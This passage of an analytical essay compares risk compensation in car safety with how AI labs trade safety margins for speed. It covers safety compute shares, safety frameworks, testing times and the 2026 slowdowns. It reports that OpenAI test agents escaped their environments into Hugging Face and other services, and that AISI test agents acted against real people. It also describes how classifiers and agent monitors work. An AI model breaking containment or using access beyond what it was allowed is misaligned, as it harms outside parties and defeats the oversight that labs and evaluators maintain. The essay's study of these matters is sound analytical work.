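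Later studies also found that seat belts save lives. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use from every American state and accounted for the possibility that danger on the roads affects how many people buckle up. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by significantly less than the government had estimated. They found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers caused this shortfall by driving less carefully. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, records that Anderson and colleagues confirmed the main result in 2023. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

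Anti-lock brakes are a better candidate for compensation because they change how a car handles. They stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can keep steering and often stops sooner. Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied taxi drivers in Munich who had been randomly given cars with or without these brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. Their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, describes six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

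Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* reports that taxi drivers with and without antilock brakes in the Munich trial crashed at the same overall rate. The two groups had different kinds of crashes, however, and those that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. This suggests that the brakes reduced harm even though they didn't reduce the number of crashes. People often overstate the result by citing it as proof that drivers use up all their protection.

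A crash rate can also stay unchanged even if nobody drives recklessly. Evans, who worked at General Motors, also studied American crashes involving the company's cars. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, even if both drivers behave as before.

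Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) then checked whether drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, they measured speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and used licence plates to work out which cars had the brakes. Cars with them were slightly faster at each site, but the differences were not significant. The study covered only speed on divided highways in daylight, so it could have missed drivers who followed other cars more closely or took bends faster.

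Mazzae and colleagues also discuss a test-track experiment in which drivers did speed up, but only after they had practised hard braking with the new system. Drivers who had merely heard about its benefits didn't go significantly faster. In a national survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, and people are unlikely to take advantage of a protection they don't know about.

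*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) used American crash data from 1995 to 2007 and found that anti-lock brakes reduced all crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fewer pedestrians died, but fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9% for cars, and nobody could explain the rise. Stability control reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by an estimated 36% for cars, so however drivers responded to it, most of the benefit remained.

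Other evidence is more favourable to Peltzman. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individual drivers and accounted for cautious people being more likely to buy safety equipment. They found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. A study of Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not, on average, change the number of driver casualties. Racing drivers have a much stronger reason than commuters to turn safety into speed. Even so, deaths in Formula One later became rare, under rules that limited the cars as well as protecting the drivers.

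A review by the Flemish research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) includes an index that safety researcher James Hedlund proposed for predicting compensation. People are more likely to compensate if they know about a protection, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour and they are free to do so. Many ordinary drivers lack at least one of these conditions. A company usually knows what its safeguards can do, profits from running faster and can change its plans, so compensation may well be stronger in companies than on the road. This is only an inference, because companies have no equivalent of a police record of every crash.

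### When features are the better choice

Using up protection is sometimes reasonable. When protection doubles for the made-up firm that pays for all its losses, it can keep its old intensity and make a net gain of 0.375, or double its intensity and make 0.5, which harms nobody else. For the firm that pays half, the same improvement raises its net gain from 0.5 to 1 but also raises other people's losses from 0.5 to 1, so the combined net gain stays at zero. Whether it is reasonable to spend a gain on features therefore depends heavily on who pays when something fails.

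Extra security work can also have a low return. Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but his assumptions lead to the lower figures.) A manager could reasonably decide that the next thousand hours would be better spent on a new feature. This argument applies much less to measures that remove a whole class of bugs at once, such as bounds checks or a move to Rust.

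Attackers also ignore most known flaws, so a company that fixed everything before release would do a lot of work for little benefit. Its customers would have to wait, and delay can itself be dangerous if the product is a medical device or a better way to call an ambulance. Releasing early also helps the company learn which flaws matter to users.

All of this assumes makers can correct their mistakes afterwards. A browser company can send out a fix overnight, but Intel had to offer replacement chips to anyone who owned a flawed Pentium, and no update can recover private messages that someone has already stolen.

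## How much of their computing do AI labs spend on safety?

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It made an unusually specific promise to give this work, over the next four years, 20% of the compute it had already secured. Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models, can use the same chips for safety experiments, for training its next model or for answering customers.

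OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, published in *Fortune*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said its compute never came close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Jan Leike, stopped coming to work after he joined the board's failed attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after that, though one said the team had been short of compute from the start.

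The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. But Leike had said publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about controlling future ones.

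According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The age of the chips matters because older ones are slower. If a team has 2% of a company's chips, and each runs a third as fast as the others, the team has about 0.7% of the company's computing power.

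### What 20% would have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, the New Yorker's 1–2% would have been on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, so it could have kept the promise only by giving the compute to other safety teams later.

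The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year. The table below assumes that OpenAI's compute grew at the same rate, starting from 100 units in the first year, all secured by the time of the pledge.

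| Year | OpenAI's compute | Share for safety at 20 units a year | Share for safety at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, a company that fully kept this promise would be giving the team less than 1% of its compute by the fourth year. The real percentages would differ, since "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. But a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total at a company growing this fast.

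### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for the compute used by all its safety work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper covers how Anthropic allocates compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). It came days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading labs to slow down together (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

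EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, while AI-driven research and development used about 12%. These categories may overlap, because an AI agent can run a safety experiment, so roughly 82% to 88% of the compute went to work that was neither safety nor AI-driven.

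The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending also separates research compute from other compute. Multiplying Anthropic's whole computing bill by 6% would therefore not give a valid estimate of its safety spending.

OpenAI's 1–2% was for one team, and other people at the company also worked on safety. Anthropic's 6% covers safety work across the company, was measured more than two years later, and is a share of a narrower total. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic is three to six times as committed to safety as OpenAI was.

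One week is a short sample, and a lab's use of compute can change a lot from week to week. Suppose safety experiments use a steady 6 units out of 100. If the lab starts a large training run that doubles its total research compute, the safety share falls to 3%. If a run ends and the total drops to 56 units, the share rises to almost 11%. Anthropic also chose the week and took the measurements itself, although it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures.

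### Which work counts as safety?

Any figure for the share of compute a lab spends on safety depends on how the lab sorts its work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way for labs to report where their compute goes, so that outsiders could check whether a lab had slowed down. Each lab would log every job its chips run, convert usage on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check the totals.

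They illustrate this with an invented lab that uses its compute as follows:

- 64% goes to research that makes models more capable.
- 4% goes to other research, including safety.
- 21% goes to serving customers, including 2% whose results the lab also uses for training.
- 4% goes to classifiers, which are smaller models that watch for misuse.
- 7% is idle.

This lab could truthfully publish several different safety shares. If all the "other research" is about safety, it makes up 4% of total compute but 5.9% of research compute (4 of 68). Adding the classifiers brings the safety share of total compute to 8%, or 8.6% if the lab leaves out idle chips. A company could choose the largest figure to look good, and a critic the smallest.

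Deciding which research counts as safety is harder than choosing a denominator, because some safety work also improves the product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it, and it later helped turn a text-completion program into ChatGPT. It is unclear whether a lab should have counted that compute as safety or as product development.

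Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research, because their category includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let a lab relabel capabilities work as safety. They don't think anyone can draw the line precisely, and they are willing to ignore activities that use very little compute.

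Those rules make sense for someone trying to limit AI progress, but they would understate how much a lab does for safety. A lab that trained its models to be more honest might get no credit for it if honesty also made them more useful. A rule that counted everything with some safety benefit would overstate safety work. Under a similar rule for security, a company could count all of Android's move to Rust as security spending. The most informative report would give both figures, one for work that is only about safety and one that also includes work with other benefits.

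Auditing would be less useful for checking the share of compute a lab spends on safety than for checking larger categories. Dean and Larsen think strong measures could limit the error in a lab's report to about 6%, even if the lab tried to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% that their hypothetical lab spends on all research outside capabilities. An auditor could confirm that a lab had cut its capabilities research from 64% to 20% of its compute, but might not notice if its safety research had halved.

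### The other labs

A proper comparison would need the same calculation from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with the same definitions and over the same weeks. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer tracks how much compute frontier labs use, including xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, but a lab's total doesn't show what the compute was used for. Even the total is hard to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, because they share chips with their parent companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud providers, so the chip owners' records don't establish their totals either.

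Financial reports won't necessarily show how much of their computing AI labs use for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but they don't have to devote a set share of resources to safety. American accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending, but not to list safety separately.

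Dean and Larsen want labs to eventually include their compute reports in financial disclosures, because misleading investors carries real penalties. They point out that a lab could still mislead people without lying, for example by moving some capabilities work to chips outside the reporting system, so they would have companies state explicitly that they aren't doing this.

### A small share of a fast-growing total

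Labs almost certainly spend far more on computing for safety than they used to, even if safety's share of the total has fallen. According to Josh You, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, or about 92 times as much. Its spending on safety compute would have fallen only if safety's share had shrunk more than 92-fold, for example from 10% to about 0.1%. The amount of computing has probably grown even faster than the spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

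The next table shows how much the computing spent on safety can grow even as its share of the total falls. It uses You's growth rates, fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, but the changes in share are hypothetical.

| What happens to the safety share each year | Amount for safety after three years, if compute spending grows fourfold a year | The same, if it grows threefold a year |
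|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 64 times | 27 times |
| It halves | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| It falls by three quarters | Unchanged | 0.4 times |

If a lab's total compute grew fourfold each year while the share it spent on safety halved each year, the lab could still report an eightfold increase in safety compute after three years. But if the hazard from its models had grown as fast as its total compute, and its safety methods had not improved, protection per unit of hazard would have fallen to an eighth of its original level.

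This kind of growth probably can't last. Epoch AI's analysis of who uses the world's AI compute estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. A lab can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Once the top labs use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend much more on how fast factories can make new ones. A lab that wants to do much more safety work will then have to devote a larger share of its compute to safety, because growth alone will no longer provide the increase.

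### The running cost of safeguards

The 6% figure covers research, but labs also use compute to protect models while customers use them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a model generate examples of each, and trains classifiers on those examples. The classifiers then check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block conversations about subjects such as making biological weapons.

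In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more compute to answer the same requests. The next version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, needed only about 1% more. It also refused fewer harmless requests. It refused about 0.05% of them, while the first version had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

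Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. The first stage reuses calculations Claude has already made while reading and answering, so it takes very little extra compute. Only conversations that look suspicious go on to a more thorough classifier, which uses more compute. If the thorough check uses 30% as much compute as the answer, for instance, but only 3% of conversations need it, it adds just 0.9% on average. The first stage can tolerate a fair number of false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

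The share of a lab's compute that goes to safety can fall because its protections have become more efficient, rather than because it has become careless. A lab that replaced the old system with the new classifiers would use about a twenty-fourth as much compute on this protection. The protection would be at least as strong, judging by Anthropic's own tests, in which about 1,700 hours of attacks turned up one serious weakness. It would then matter whether the lab used the saved compute to check for more kinds of misuse or to serve more customers.

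This kind of overhead also grows without anyone deciding to spend more on safety. If a lab answers four times as many requests with the same classifiers, it uses four times as much compute to check them. Compute for safety research doesn't rise automatically with sales, and research teams have to compete for it whenever budgets are set, as Superalignment did.

Labs also monitor the AI agents they use in their own research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports Anthropic's figures. In August 2026, the company's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads what the agents have already done and selects about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which around 50 go to a person.

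### Does safety research need people more than chips?

Anthropic warned against reading its 6% as a measure of its overall effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, IT之家 reports. A researcher who writes a plan for handling a dangerous model, or reads transcripts to see where an agent misbehaved, may need little more than a laptop. If training runs use most of a lab's research compute, a well-staffed safety programme could still account for only a few percent of it.

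This is a good reason not to expect a safety share of 50%, but it doesn't show that 6% is enough. Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Every research team would like more chips, so a refused request doesn't prove much by itself. To show that its safety work has enough compute, a lab could publish how often it turns down requests from safety researchers and from everyone else.

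A simple model gives a sense of how much compute might matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one in which

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In Tadepalli's model, quadrupling a team's compute without adding staff speeds up progress by about 87%, while quadrupling its staff without adding compute speeds it up by about 114%. Quadrupling both makes progress four times as fast. The model is about AI research in general, and the exponent for compute is probably lower in much safety work. But Tadepalli's point applies to any experimental research, because people can't find out which of their ideas work without running experiments.

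Compute is also starting to supply research labour as well as run experiments. According to Anthropic's measurements, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. When AI agents can do a researcher's job, a lab could expand its safety work by giving them more chips, without having to hire more of the few people who know the field. As this happens, the argument that safety research needs little compute gets weaker, and the share of compute spent on safety becomes a better measure of a lab's effort.

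Staff counts would be a useful check, but the available ones are rough. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. If Superalignment already had about 25 people then, it made up roughly 3% of the staff. That figure leaves out OpenAI's other safety teams, and the total includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Spending on safety staff is also hard to trace, because Epoch AI's spending breakdown can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, let alone its safety staff from everyone else. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone could use it to count safety vacancies, although a posting doesn't show whether the company filled the job.

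Safety also makes up a small share of publications. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. This estimate covers the whole field, most of which is outside the frontier labs, and ends before Superalignment existed. Counting only the labs' own papers could easily overstate safety's share of their research, because labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research.

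Some of the most expensive things a lab does for safety use hardly any compute. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic's record, citing among other things its huge compute deals and its heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which lists choices from the past year that he thought had cost the company a lot commercially. They include adopting biological safeguards strict enough to put off some customers, supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

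## Do AI labs use their gains to widen the margin or to move faster?

A lab can give safety work plenty of compute and staff and still release a model before anyone has tested it properly. If AI agents halve the work of building a model, the lab has to decide whether to use the weeks it saves for testing or for an earlier release. Labs publish safety frameworks, which set out which abilities trigger which tests and safeguards, partly to make that decision before a model is ready and a rival has announced its own.

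### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready. The policy also included a numerical safety margin, which is rare in AI.

The margin was measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing, a lab that adopts it doubles its effective compute without adding chips. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them while its effective compute was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that had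 just passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short (6 divided by 4). Anthropic wanted this buffer so that training could safely continue during testing.

A safety buffer measured in compute lasts fewer days when progress speeds up. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The factor of 1.5 then gives the company about eight and a half weeks to finish its tests and prepare safeguards. If progress doubles in speed, to 144-fold a year, the same factor gives it just over four weeks. Unless testing has sped up too, the margin has halved.

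The factor of six was also hard to check. To know that a model triggers the test at a sixth of the dangerous level, you need to know what a model with six times its effective compute can do, and usually nobody has built one yet.

In October 2024 Anthropic revised the policy. It kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months instead of three for improvements made after training, to avoid rushed tests. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and promised regular public risk reports instead. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It had also found that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company probably couldn't achieve some of the safeguards planned for more dangerous models alone. According to *Time*, it kept a narrower promise to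 delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument about other developers has some merit, since a pause by one lab does little to reduce the hazard from other labs' models. But any lab can use it, including the leader, if it isn't sure it is ahead. If three labs are at about the same level, each could sincerely believe that another is ahead, and none would have to delay. The old rule applied to Anthropic whatever its rivals did. That made it more burdensome, but it also kept the safety margin in place when rivals were close, which is when a lab is most tempted to cut it.

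### OpenAI's thresholds and the clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, a shorter interval than Anthropic's. The April 2025 version relies on two thresholds. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have such safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

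The 2025 version also added a clause saying that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

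The conditions are sensible, but the last one guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose three labs score 10, 8 and 5 on a scale of protection, and the first two are willing to drop to one point above the least careful lab. Both can drop to 6. If the third lab then drops to 3, they can drop to 4 and still have been more protective than it was at every step. The promise not to add meaningfully to overall risk could stop this decline. But each small step may look harmless when a rival has already released something worse, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as meaningful.

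Like Anthropic's change ten months later, the clause makes one company's safety margin depend on what other companies do. OpenAI announces any use of it, so outsiders can at least see when competition has changed the margin.

### How long do testers get?

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a 2025 model, got less than a week. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

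Automation is a fair answer for tests that people already know how to write, because a computer can run thousands of known questions overnight. It helps less with the problem the GPT-4 tester described, where people took two months to think of looking in the right place.

Testing times for later models are public only for individual cases, not as a series. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ten business days of access. That is more than some o3 testers got and far less than the six months for GPT-4. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Ten days with this information may be more useful than a month with only the model. An evaluation of this kind also depends more on the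 company's honesty, and METR let Anthropic review and edit its summary before approving the text.

The time before release also matters less than it used to, because a lab's own staff and agents use a model long before customers do. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. Labs have started giving evaluators access at that stage. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described a pilot in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company.

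### The August 2026 slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI learned how dangerous a model can be before release, when agents it was testing broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name at first, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's later technical report revealed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June.

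OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and its largest runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success). It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use software tools.

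OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was running on its public products at the time of the breach and concluded that they would have prevented it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If so, the company already had a working protection with tolerable overhead but, as with bounds checks in C++, had not turned it on everywhere it was needed.

Critics asked whether the model had already crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the threshold's wording left room for dispute, because it referred to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this breach might not have been severe enough to count.

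On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Astra was an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI slowed its development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

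OpenAI reported on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many other research jobs were waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments, starting with safety research. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

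The post also described a new monitoring system, in which small detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers handle customers' requests in much the same way. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all RL training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and for any use of Astra with tools.

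OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model, which also happens during RL training when the model attempts tasks. The increase in OpenAI's total compute is smaller. If the monitored work made up 30% of the total, for example, monitoring would add 6%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the expense on to customers.

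Among the protections with a published overhead, 20% is high. Anthropic's first classifiers added about as much, and a redesign cut that to about 1%, so OpenAI may be able to reduce its overhead too. If OpenAI's total compute grows threefold a year, as Josh You estimates its spending does, two months of growth would cover a 20% overhead on everything the company runs. A company growing that quickly could have absorbed the overhead before the breach.

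### What OpenAI released afterwards

The slowdown delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that, if suitably equipped, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after first raising the alarm. *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

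OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI had argued in August that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so by its own reasoning, blocking this work would reduce safety as well as sales.

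This is some of the better evidence, by the standards set out at the start, against the claim that gains go to features. A lab delayed its best model, interrupted its training and took on a large overhead, though no law required it to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. But most of them came within weeks of a very public failure, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have acted as quickly without one. Site Isolation followed a similar course, with years of preparation and then a rush after Spectre.

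It is also unclear how much safety margin the 27 days added. Astra was more dangerous than its predecessors and had stronger safeguards, and outsiders have no common unit for comparing the added danger with the added protection. The quick release could mean that OpenAI solved the problem efficiently, perhaps because much of the work had begun in July. It could also mean that the release date limited how much evidence the company was prepared to wait for.

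The rules kept changing after the release. OpenAI had said in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The proposal is modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers present evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

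On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for each stage from research to release. Training now runs without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When staff order a research job to stop, the model's output must end within 35 seconds. That limit is much shorter than the 30 minutes allowed for raising an alert, but it doesn't include the time taken to decide to stop the job.

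Testers outside the labs had the same trouble with containment. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). More capable models had made the tests more hazardous, so AISI put some of the effort it could have used for testing into making the tests safe.

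### Is Anthropic moving faster?

When OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to. METR had just begun studying how fast Anthropic was moving. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff examined the company's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews with employees. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

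Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

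The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models improved on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, you could make a case for a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace.

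In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that research capacity has to much more than double for overall progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.) Models improve because labs use more compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. As in Tadepalli's model, progress on methods depends on both labour and compute. If labour and compute matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes about nine times the labour. After allowing for various uncertainties and for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that research capacity has to grow very roughly tenfold.

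Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. A researcher told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested because programming a single experiment could take up to two days. With AI's help, they now test far more.

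If these estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic made a very large capability gain in about a year and used a good part of it to make models more capable sooner. The estimates don't show how much also went to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, which was the part of the assessment most directly relevant to where the gain went, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

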